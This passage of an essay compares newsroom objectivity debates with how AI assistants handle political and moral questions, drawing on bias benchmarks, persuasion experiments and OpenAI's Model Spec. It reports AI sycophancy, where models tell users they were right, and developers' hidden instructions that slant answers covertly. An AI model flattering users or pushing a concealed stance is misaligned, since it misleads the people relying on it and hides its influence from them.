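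The pledge Lowery proposed is more modest than the phrase "moral clarity" suggests. In the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Reckoning Over Objectivity, Led by Black Journalists*, he asks journalists to replace the promise never to reveal a personal bias with promises to be accurate, to seek out people they are inclined to disagree with, and to ask equally hard questions of people they are inclined to agree with. A reporter could keep these new promises without disclosing a standpoint or taking a position.

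Lowery says his critics misread him. In a later article for Columbia Journalism Review, he wrote that the objection was "less about the principle than the way it has been applied in practice". He also quoted Dean Baquet, a former executive editor of the *Times*, who understood him to be telling newspapers that they weren't living up to their own definition of objectivity. In 2026 he wrote in Mosaic Theory's *On journalistic "objectivity"* that the 2020 essay had explicitly endorsed the practice of objectivity. His critics' reading is somewhat understandable, since the essay also said that no journalistic process is objective.

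Reason's *Journalists Abandoning 'Objectivity' for 'Moral Clarity'* predicted that Lowery's approach would produce "a scoldier and less accurate journalism". The worry about accuracy is more serious. A reporter who is already sure who deserves the blame has less reason to keep checking, and Lippmann's confidence didn't help him notice the flaw in his case against Japanese Americans. But most of the faults Lowery described were also failures to check, such as reporters repeating what the police told them.

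Some senior editors came to agree with part of Lowery's case. Leonard Downie, a former executive editor of *The Washington Post*, and Andrew Heyward, a former president of CBS News, wrote the report *Beyond Objectivity* (2023) for Arizona State University, drawing on interviews with more than 75 journalists and news executives. Many of those interviewed thought objectivity was outdated or led to false balance. Downie and Heyward recommended that newsrooms diversify their staff, explain their work to the public and decide openly what values they stand for. Downie had been so strict about detachment that he stopped voting while he was a senior editor at the *Post*, yet he wrote that he had never understood what "objectivity" meant and had aimed for accuracy, fairness and nonpartisanship.

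The interviews are good evidence of what influential journalists had come to think, but they can't show that newsrooms following the advice produce more accurate news, or that readers notice.

### The case for objectivity

Martin Baron, who also ran *The Washington Post*, replied there in March 2023 with *We want objective judges and doctors. Why not journalists too?* He had been Lowery's editor, and they had clashed over Lowery's posts on Twitter. Baron points out that people expect objectivity from many professionals who plainly have opinions. A patient, for example, wants a diagnosis based on tests, and would leave a doctor who said he would rely on his own prejudices because nobody is free of them.

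Baron also rejects the usual description of the objectivity he defends. In his view, it doesn't require false balance or euphemisms, so he and Lowery would probably both write that the police shot someone. Nor does it mean that journalists lack moral convictions. He thinks they should start with an open mind, investigate thoroughly, and then plainly tell the public what they found.

Baron relies on a distinction from Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel's *The Elements of Journalism* (2001) between an objective method and an objective journalist. On this account, journalists need an objective method because they aren't objective themselves, so critics who point out that reporters have values haven't found a fault in the method.

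This is the best reply to premise 3, at least for factual claims. It defends the neutral voice less well, because a journalist can use the method without the voice, as Ida B. Wells did. Baron's examples have the same limitation. A judge hears both sides, then announces a verdict with reasons, and is supposed to withdraw from any case in which he has a personal interest. That is close to what Rosen wants from journalists. The comparison with doctors works because doctor and patient usually agree that the patient should get better, but people in Riverton disagree about whether the town's finances matter more than its children's swimming.

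Sulzberger (2023), the publisher of *The New York Times*, defends the tradition in *Journalism's Essential Value* but prefers to call it "independence". NewsBusters' *NY Times Publisher* (2023) quotes him defining this as a commitment to "following facts wherever they lead". Reporters who want a particular outcome, even a good one, have a motive to drop a fact that would hurt it. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), he said that crusading for a better world was the wrong role for the *Times* and other major news organisations, though he had no complaint about outlets with a declared point of view.

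WNYC Studios' *A. G. Sulzberger on Bias and Objectivity at The New York Times* discusses what a large and diverse democracy needs for its people to govern themselves together. Sulzberger says traditionalists had assumed their case was obvious, while much of the intellectual effort went into the opposite case. The need for common ground is a reason for a neutral newspaper to restrain its opinions, even if its staff's opinions are good. Readers who disagree about taxes can still use the same account of what a tax raised, but half of them will stop reading if every report includes a verdict on what the tax should be.

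NewsBusters, a conservative site, mocks Sulzberger for admitting to a "metropolitan sensibility" instead of a bias, and for citing complaints from the left and right as if they counted in the paper's favour. Rosen had made the second criticism 13 years earlier. The first resembles Lowery's argument. NewsBusters and Lowery both say that a newsroom mistakes its members' shared background for neutrality, but they see different groups as dominant and would disagree about which stories are distorted. Independence from parties and advertisers doesn't protect an editor from this mistake, because a shared background doesn't feel like outside pressure.

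### What surveys show about balance and trust

Journalists and the public disagree about balance. In 2022 the Pew Research Center asked almost 12,000 American journalists whether journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage. 44 per cent said yes, while 55 per cent said that not every side always deserves it. Among American adults, 76 per cent wanted equal coverage and 22 per cent didn't.

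In the same survey, 82 per cent of the journalists said journalists should keep their own views out of their reporting, though only 55 per cent thought they mostly managed to. Many journalists therefore reject automatic balance but still think they should leave their opinions out, which is close to Baron's position. The public's answer is harder to interpret because Pew didn't name a topic. Someone who wants equal coverage of every side may be thinking of an election, and might answer differently about the claim that vaccines cause autism.

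Gallup found in September 2025 that 28 per cent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly, down from about 70 per cent in the 1970s. The 2025 figure was 51 per cent among Democrats and 8 per cent among Republicans.

Both sides can explain the decline in trust. Defenders of neutrality can say that people stopped trusting journalists because journalists started taking sides. Critics can reply that trust had already fallen to 32 per cent by 2016, four years before Lowery's essay, while most large newspapers still professed neutrality. Over the same decades, partisan cable channels and the internet also spread in the United States, politicians attacked the press, and trust in many other institutions fell. Gallup's question doesn't separate these causes or show which outlets people had in mind.

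Pew's figures don't settle the matter either, because people can want equal coverage in principle and still distrust a newspaper that provides it. A better test would give readers two versions of the same story, one in a neutral voice and one that discloses the reporter's standpoint. The Swedish researchers Michael Karlsson, Christer Clerwall and Lars Nord did something similar in 2014 by adding features such as explanations of how journalists had chosen and framed a story. The added features made almost no difference to how credible readers found the story. But the study tested openness about the work more than openness about the journalist's politics, so Rosen's prediction could still be right.

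Even a clear result would show only what people trust. A newspaper might win more trust by flattering its readers, and an assistant could do so more easily because it can adjust each answer to its reader.

### An assistant that says it has no opinions

One of OpenAI's approved replies on affirmative action begins, "I don't have any opinions on that". Baron, by contrast, says that reporters have opinions and should control for them.

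Whether the denial is true depends partly on whether a language model can hold an opinion at all, which philosophers dispute. But a model's answers can have consistent leanings, which researchers can measure. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of different groups of Americans. The models matched some groups much better than others, and training on human feedback had moved some of them towards the views of liberal and well-educated people. Those models are now old, but newer ones also learn from text that people wrote and from judgements about which answers are good, so they probably have leanings too.

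The denial also doesn't fit the rest of the 2025 text. If the same user then asked whether slavery should be legal, the assistant would have to state a moral view. OpenAI's default on honesty bars the assistant from making intentionally untrue statements and withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. A user told that the assistant has no opinions may conclude that nothing could have biased its summary of the arguments.

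A more accurate reply would be that OpenAI designed the assistant not to take sides on this question. That is true whatever philosophers decide about machine minds. The user would also learn that people made the choice and could be asked to defend it.

OpenAI can fairly answer that it has already disclosed this by publishing the Model Spec. Few newspapers have published anything as detailed about how they choose their words. But most people who ask ChatGPT about affirmative action won't have read the Model Spec, and a one-sentence disclosure in the reply would reach them.

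An assistant has no home town or voting record to disclose, as a reporter does, but it could disclose who has given it instructions. The clearest case of a hidden standpoint in the 2025 text is the developer's instruction to oppose affirmative action, because the user sees only a confident "No". OpenAI allows this in other companies' products, but says that in ChatGPT the assistant must not let third parties introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Newspapers normally label an advertiser's column as an advertisement, and a developer's chatbot could carry a similar label.

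The assistant could also disclose an interest. In another example, a user asks for a critique of OpenAI for not releasing all its models openly. OpenAI approves an answer that begins the critique at once and rejects one in which the assistant says it can't criticise the company that made it. OpenAI chose the better answer, but the rejected one tells the user who made the assistant, and the opening of the approved one doesn't. Newspapers often mention their owner's interest when they report on the owner's other companies. The assistant could do the same in half a sentence, then criticise OpenAI as harshly as the user wants.

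Someone who is persuaded that neutral answers hide a standpoint can ask for disclosure without asking the assistant to take a stand on affirmative action. Taking a stand would be a much bigger change, because an assistant that gave millions of people the same opinion could influence far more people than a columnist can.

### Refusal as "a form of agenda"

OpenAI accepts a version of Rosen's argument when it calls an assistant's refusal to answer "a form of agenda" that endorses the status quo.

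The claim is convincing in OpenAI's own example, where an assistant that declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre would be doing what the Chinese government's censors want. But it goes too far as a general rule, since a teacher who refuses to discuss abortion with a class isn't endorsing the country's abortion law. A more accurate claim is that refusals have effects whatever the motive, and that they tend to help those who benefit when people know less.

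On that weaker claim, a full discussion that ends without a verdict is better than a refusal, because the user learns the facts and the arguments. But while a neutral answer about euthanasia doesn't consistently favour supporters or opponents, it does little to challenge existing law, whether that law permits euthanasia or bans it. That may seem a small bias to someone who can live comfortably with either law, but not to a dying patient who wants help that the law forbids, or to the mother in Little Rock.

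OpenAI has argued that even silence can have a standpoint, so it can't consistently defend its neutral default by saying that a neutral answer has none. It can still appeal to users' autonomy or to the danger that a company will be confidently wrong.

Its ban on pursuing an agenda through selective emphasis only makes sense as a ban on emphasis chosen for a purpose, because every answer emphasises some things and leaves out others. But a model with no purpose of its own could leave out Black Mississippians' view of segregation because most of its sources did. Users would be as badly informed as if the model had meant to mislead them, and nobody could discover the problem by looking for a motive.

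Examining the answers themselves is more useful. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of political bias that scored models for stating political opinions as their own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing political questions without good reason. This is a broader check than the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* made when it read a reporter's tweets. But OpenAI also wrote the standards that another model used to grade the answers, so a standpoint that most of its staff share could still pass as neutral.

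## How an AI assistant differs from a newspaper

OpenAI wrote the standards for its own test of political bias, while Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, took its standards partly from newsrooms. Forum AI interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence officials about how they judge political information, turned their reasoning into written rules, and used those rules to grade ChatGPT and three competitors. So people already use newsroom norms to decide which assistants count as neutral, although an assistant's job differs from a newspaper's in ways that affect how valuable neutrality is.

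### Grading chatbots by newsroom rules

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* how Forum AI arrived at its rules. Experts from different professions tended to start by identifying what kind of question the user had asked, because an answer that is neutral for one question can be slanted for another. The rules also start with the type of question. If a user asks for the case for one side, the assistant should make it, and refusing counts as a failure of neutrality. If a question has a false or insulting premise, the assistant should correct it without slanting the answer the other way. "Should" questions need a balanced answer that doesn't steer the user. An assistant that calls a subject nuanced has to show that it is, and can't use the word to disguise a one-sided answer.

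Suppose a Riverton resident asks why the council is lying about the swimming pool's losses. Under these rules, ChatGPT should say that the accounts show a loss of $390,000, but it should not go on to defend the closure. If the resident asks whether the town should keep the pool, ChatGPT should give both sides. A good local reporter would do much the same. Goldfarb and colleagues say that their rules closely mirror the norms of major news outlets, government agencies and political institutions.

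In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) used the rules to test four models current in May 2026. They collected 3,135 political questions, nearly half of them from forums and social media. AI graders, which they had first adjusted to reproduce the verdicts of human experts, marked about 12,500 answers.

| Model | Answers judged neutral | Answers with no false claim | Direction of slanted answers |
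|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 4.9 left for each 1 right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 12.7 left for each 1 right |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 91.1% | 15.5 left for each 1 right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 4.2 right for each 1 left |

ChatGPT made the fewest false statements but failed on neutrality in a quarter of its answers, so a model, like a reporter, can evidently be good at verification and poor at detachment. The accuracy figures are rough, partly because one false claim fails a whole answer. Claude's answers, for example, contained 17 checkable claims on average, and only about 4 per cent of those were false. The AI fact-checker also agreed with human experts on only about three quarters of claims in a trial, and tended to reject true ones.

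The neutrality grader agreed with the experts on about 86 per cent of answers. But it runs on a Claude model, and the fact-checker runs on GPT models, so each may be lenient towards answers that resemble its own.

The experts agreed more about whether an answer was neutral (0.72) than about whether a claim was true (0.39), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Many journalists would have expected the reverse. Wilde and colleagues found that most disagreements about facts concerned how strict to be, for example whether there was enough support for a claim about what "most states" say. The experts had a flowchart for judging neutrality. People can agree on how to apply a detailed rule even if the rule is bad, so the 0.72 is evidence that the flowchart is usable, not that it defines neutrality correctly. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that a different panel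 of equally qualified experts might have set a different standard.

Forum AI keeps its test questions secret so that AI companies can't train their models to pass. It also keeps the full flowchart secret, which is harder to justify. Critics can argue about OpenAI's examples on Independence Day or the jirga, but they have only a summary of Forum AI's flowchart.

### Asking both sides whether they approve

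Stray proposes calling an answer neutral when people on each side approve of it equally, a test that needs no panel of experts. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, including abortion and the death penalty. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts and collected five models' ordinary answers. They also had GPT-5.4 write three answers to each question: one arguing for, one arguing against, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each.

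Stray and colleagues compare answers by their average approval from each of the two sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. They first discard any answer if another gets higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the rest, they pick the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

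The balanced answers scored 0.68 with people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 with people on the liberal side. Answers arguing for a participant's own side scored about 0.75, and answers arguing for the other side scored less than 0.5. So people approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that agreed with them. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals. On 12 of the 20 issues, the balanced answer ranked as the most neutral of the eight.

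Balance reduced approval much more on some moral questions. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". BuzzFeed's editor had said almost the same about LGBT equality. Participants who disliked balanced answers complained of false both-sidesism more often than those who disliked ordinary answers. Others, across all types of answer, found it dehumanising when a model applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral problem. Strong dislike was rare, though. Only 4 per cent of ratings of balanced answers were very low, compared with 7 per cent for ordinary ones.

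Approval is a poor measure of what people learn. Koehler's participants formed a less accurate picture of expert opinion after reading one comment from each side, and nothing in the experiment suggests they minded. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from their opponents, and these objections to push models towards the facts. They leave that for future work. This effect seems less likely when both sides believe the same mistake.

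Someone also has to decide which views count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest including positions according to how many people hold them. Under the method they favour, if an answer has room for *k* positions, any group with a shared view that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population is guaranteed a place. In 1958, 4 per cent of Americans approved of interracial marriages like the Lovings', so an answer would have needed room for 25 positions to guarantee them a place.

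### What each test would count as false balance

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with five wordings per topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. Besides the stated opinions, uneven coverage and refusals mentioned earlier, OpenAI's grader checked for answers that dismissed or amplified the user's view.

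None of these faults is false balance. An answer could give a vaccine sceptic too much room without losing marks under these headings. Giving the sceptic too little room might lose marks if the grader considered the sceptic's view legitimate, because OpenAI penalises uneven coverage "where multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Forum AI has a rule against treating a poorly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one, which covers false balance in Boykoff and Boykoff's sense. Under Stray and colleagues' definition, false balance matters only if it makes people disapprove.

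Anthropic tests whether a model treats requests from opposite sides alike, and it had GPT-5 regrade the answers to 250 prompts as a check. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them, while polite and neutral, didn't do what the user had asked. Such a pair resembles a newspaper report that prints one councillor's argument and mentions only that the other was present.

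None of the four tests separates moral questions from partisan ones. Forum AI comes closest with its category of "should" questions, but it classifies slant only as left or right in the American sense. OpenAI took its topics from party platforms and from cultural disputes such as parenting. The issues Stray and colleagues used all involve values, but all are public policies that divide Americans. Even among these issues, opinions on the death penalty were almost unrelated to whether a participant was generally liberal or conservative, so a test for partisan slant could easily miss a model that always favoured abolishing it.

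Political parties take no position on many everyday moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to put a parent in a care home or to lie to a dying friend. These tests wouldn't show how a model handles such questions. They also start from topics that divide people now, so they would probably miss a model that gave a balanced answer on slavery.

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed political bias, while Wilde and colleagues failed a quarter of the answers they collected from it. The models and standards differed, but most of the gap probably comes from which answers each counted. OpenAI's figure covers all answers, including recipes and code, and OpenAI attributes it partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. Even a rate this low could mean many biased answers. In July 2025 ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day, according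 to OpenAI, and 0.01 per cent of that is 250,000.

### One company and hundreds of millions of users

ChatGPT has more users than any newspaper has had readers, and newspapers with different politics correct and attack one another. If ChatGPT gives every user the same opinion on euthanasia, a small effect on each of them could change public opinion across a country.

Experiments suggest that talking to an AI model can modestly shift voters' preferences. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. Likely Trump voters who talked to a model supporting Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters who talked to one supporting Trump moved 1.5 points towards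 him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved more, by about 10 points.

Lin and colleagues told their models to persuade, which OpenAI's default forbids unless a user asks. Potter and colleagues' *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) is closer to ordinary use because its three models were not told to persuade anyone. After 935 registered voters each discussed the candidates with one of the models, the Democrats' lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. In 2026, Mernyk and colleagues found that even a nonpartisan AI voter guide affected how people intended to vote.

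An assistant therefore can't avoid influencing people by being neutral, and it shouldn't try to. Stray and colleagues point out that a model designed never to change anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them. The experiments give OpenAI a reason to be careful about adding its own verdict to those facts.

In the earlier calculation, the confidence needed to declare a question settled depended on the ratio of *C*, the harm of false consensus, to *B*, the harm of false balance. A tenfold increase in audience alone would multiply both harms by ten and leave the required confidence unchanged. But when one company answers so many people, fewer of them hear a rival who might expose its mistake, so *C* grows faster than *B*. If the lack of rivals doubles *C* from nine times *B* to eighteen times, the required confidence rises from 90 to about 95 per cent. Scale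 thus strengthens the case for neutrality on open questions, but the question of whether slavery is wrong still easily qualifies as settled.

### Private conversations and personal advice

The Harvard students could trace the word "torture" through a century of newspapers because every reader got the same articles. Two neighbours who ask ChatGPT about abortion can get differently slanted answers and never find out. Outsiders can only ask the model their own questions and hope that other users get similar answers.

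This privacy is a reason to distrust a company's discretion, but it doesn't necessarily favour neutrality, because a plain verdict is easier to monitor than a neutral summary. A researcher can ask a model a thousand times whether euthanasia is wrong and count the answers. To find a slant in a thousand balanced summaries, the researcher needs something like Forum AI's flowchart. Privacy is a better argument for publishing the rules in detail than for adopting any particular rule.

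The user has also asked for help. Readers of a news story about a hospital didn't come for the reporter's moral opinion, but a woman who asks an AI assistant whether it would be wrong to stop visiting her abusive father wants help making a decision. A survey of cultural attitudes to duty to parents would be a poor reply. The decision is mainly hers and affects few other people, so there is little danger of one company shaping a society's laws. On questions like this, her request considerably weakens the case for neutrality. A request for help matters less when the question is what the law should be, because other people will have to live under that law.

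People may not notice how much an assistant's moral advice affects them. In a 2023 experiment, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave 767 Americans a dilemma in which sacrificing one person would save five. Each participant first read advice from ChatGPT arguing either for or against the sacrifice. Their judgements moved towards the advice they had read, but 80 per cent said they would have answered the same way without it. An assistant that gives moral advice should therefore include its reasons, so that the user can examine them as well as the conclusion.

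### Arguing back

A ChatGPT user who disagrees can object at once or ask for the other side, while a newspaper reader can write a letter and wait. This difference somewhat weakens the case for neutrality.

But the same back-and-forth makes a model more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. A model can answer the objections a user actually raises, whereas a columnist has to guess them in advance. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, and arguing back gives a user a better defence only if the replies are true.

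### Hidden instructions, flattery and blame

A newspaper's owner can pressure its editor, but all the readers see the result. A developer can instruct a model to take a stance without showing users the instruction. OpenAI said in the 2025 text that it gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". A chatbot that keeps refusing to answer can lose customers, but one that leaves out the arguments for affirmative action without saying so is much less likely to, because customers can't leave over an instruction they don't know about.

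Changing a model's stance takes little work. Andrew Hall, who also worked on Forum AI's tests, and two colleagues made many models more neutral with a small change to the prompt, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Making a model partisan is just as easy. In *Biased LLMs can influence political decision-making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer as a partisan would. They then had 299 Democrats and Republicans consult the models about unfamiliar political topics and about how to divide a city's budget. Participants moved towards the model's slant even when it went against their own politics.

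A neutral default doesn't protect users from this, since the developer can switch it off. It may even do some harm if people who have learned to trust ChatGPT's neutrality assume every product built on the same model is neutral too. A label like the one on an advertiser's column would protect them better.

Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Editors flatter their readers too, but every reader gets the same newspaper. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own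 lives. People who got flattering answers became surer that they had been right, were less willing to make peace, and trusted the flattering model more.

An assistant that is free to give moral verdicts will be prone to giving each user the one they want, so two people on opposite sides of a quarrel could both be told they are right. An assistant that gives no verdicts has fewer chances to do this, which is a good argument for neutrality. Fixing a verdict in advance, as OpenAI intends to do for slavery, would also guard against flattery, but OpenAI can't do that for millions of private quarrels. OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent to no benefit. Mowshowitz quotes a warning in the October 2026 text against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". In OpenAI's own bias test, though, emotionally charged questions still biased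 the models' answers, and charged liberal questions did so most.

Finally, nobody signs ChatGPT's answers. Historians can hold Walter Lippmann responsible for his column of February 1942, and *The Washington Post* could publicly correct its story about the Wuhan laboratory. OpenAI can change how its model answers, but people the model has already misinformed usually won't hear about the change. A speaker who can't be held to account should be slower to pass judgement, so this also favours neutrality, though not strongly. Newspapers have long taken responsibility for unsigned editorials, and OpenAI could do the same for ChatGPT's answers.

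### Is eating meat wrong?

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether eating meat is wrong, and gives no other context. The facts are fairly clear. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and biologists widely accept that birds and mammals can suffer. Most adults can be healthy on a well-planned vegetarian diet. By the United Nations' estimate, livestock cause about an eighth of greenhouse gas emissions. The assistant could use these facts in very different answers. One that followed strict balance might read:

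> People disagree about this. Critics say that farm animals suffer, that most people can be healthy without meat, and that livestock contribute to climate change. Defenders say that human interests come first, that meat is nutritious and important to many cultures, and that farmers can raise animals humanely. It depends on your values.

This answer has the same fault as OpenAI's sample answer on taxes. The critics' point about suffering describes the lives of many animals today, while the defenders' point about humane farming describes how those animals could live. To compare the two, a user would need to know how much meat comes from each kind of farm, which the answer leaves out.

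For due weight, the assistant has to choose whose opinions to count. If it goes by what Americans eat, it might answer:

> Nearly everyone eats meat, and most religious traditions allow it, often with rules about how to kill the animal. People value meat as food and as part of their culture, and farmers make a living from it. Many think using animals is acceptable if we avoid cruelty. About 5 per cent of Americans are vegetarian or vegan, some of them because they think killing animals for food is wrong.

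Even this gives the critics more than their share, since 5 per cent of a 70-word answer is three or four words. If the assistant counted philosophers instead, it would divide the space almost evenly, since about 48 per cent of them accept eating meat. Users would learn little from the first version, because they already know that most people eat meat, but the near-even split among philosophers would surprise many of them.

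An assistant that disclosed its judgement might write:

> It depends mainly on how the animal lived. Most meat comes from intensive farms, where chickens and pigs live in close confinement, and there is good evidence that they suffer. I think that is a strong reason to avoid this meat if you can eat well without it. That assumes an animal's pain matters a good deal, even if less than yours. Someone who rejects the assumption can reasonably disagree, and philosophers are about evenly divided. My training by OpenAI may also have influenced my view.

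And a plain verdict might be:

> Yes, if you can eat well without it. Farming makes animals suffer, and enjoying the taste doesn't justify that.

The plain verdict is the easiest to understand, but it gives the user the least to work with, because someone who disagrees can't tell whether the disagreement is about how farms treat animals or how much animals matter. It also has the weakest support. Someone guided by how philosophers divide on the question would be about 50 per cent sure of it, far short of the 90 or 95 per cent that the earlier calculation required.

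OpenAI's exception covers fundamental human rights violations, so no treatment of animals could qualify, however strong the case against meat. The assistant could call factory farming wrong only under the clause about questions with no valid opposing perspective. In the breeder example, OpenAI rejected even the mild suggestion that adopting a dog is the more ethical choice, so it would probably want something close to the strictly balanced answer. Forum AI would probably pass that answer too, unless a grader applied the rule on false equivalence to the line about humane farming. It would fail the last two answers for steering.

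The disclosed judgement is the most informative answer. It describes how most farmed animals live, identifies the assumption its conclusion depends on, and reports how philosophers are divided. It would also influence people. In a 2020 study, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned some of 1,332 university students to read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism. Afterwards, the share of those students' campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while the other students' purchases didn't change. If an assistant had even a fraction of that effect on hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI would change what countries eat and how many farmers stay in business.

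Most of the answer's value comes from sentences other than the one that gives the judgement. The assistant could leave out that sentence and the two that depend on it and still describe the farms, ask how much an animal's pain matters, and say that philosophers are divided on whether eating meat is wrong. The user would have nearly everything needed to reach a conclusion, and OpenAI would not be campaigning for vegetarianism. But if factory farming is as wrong as its critics believe, later generations may read that answer the way people now read a neutral article about segregation.
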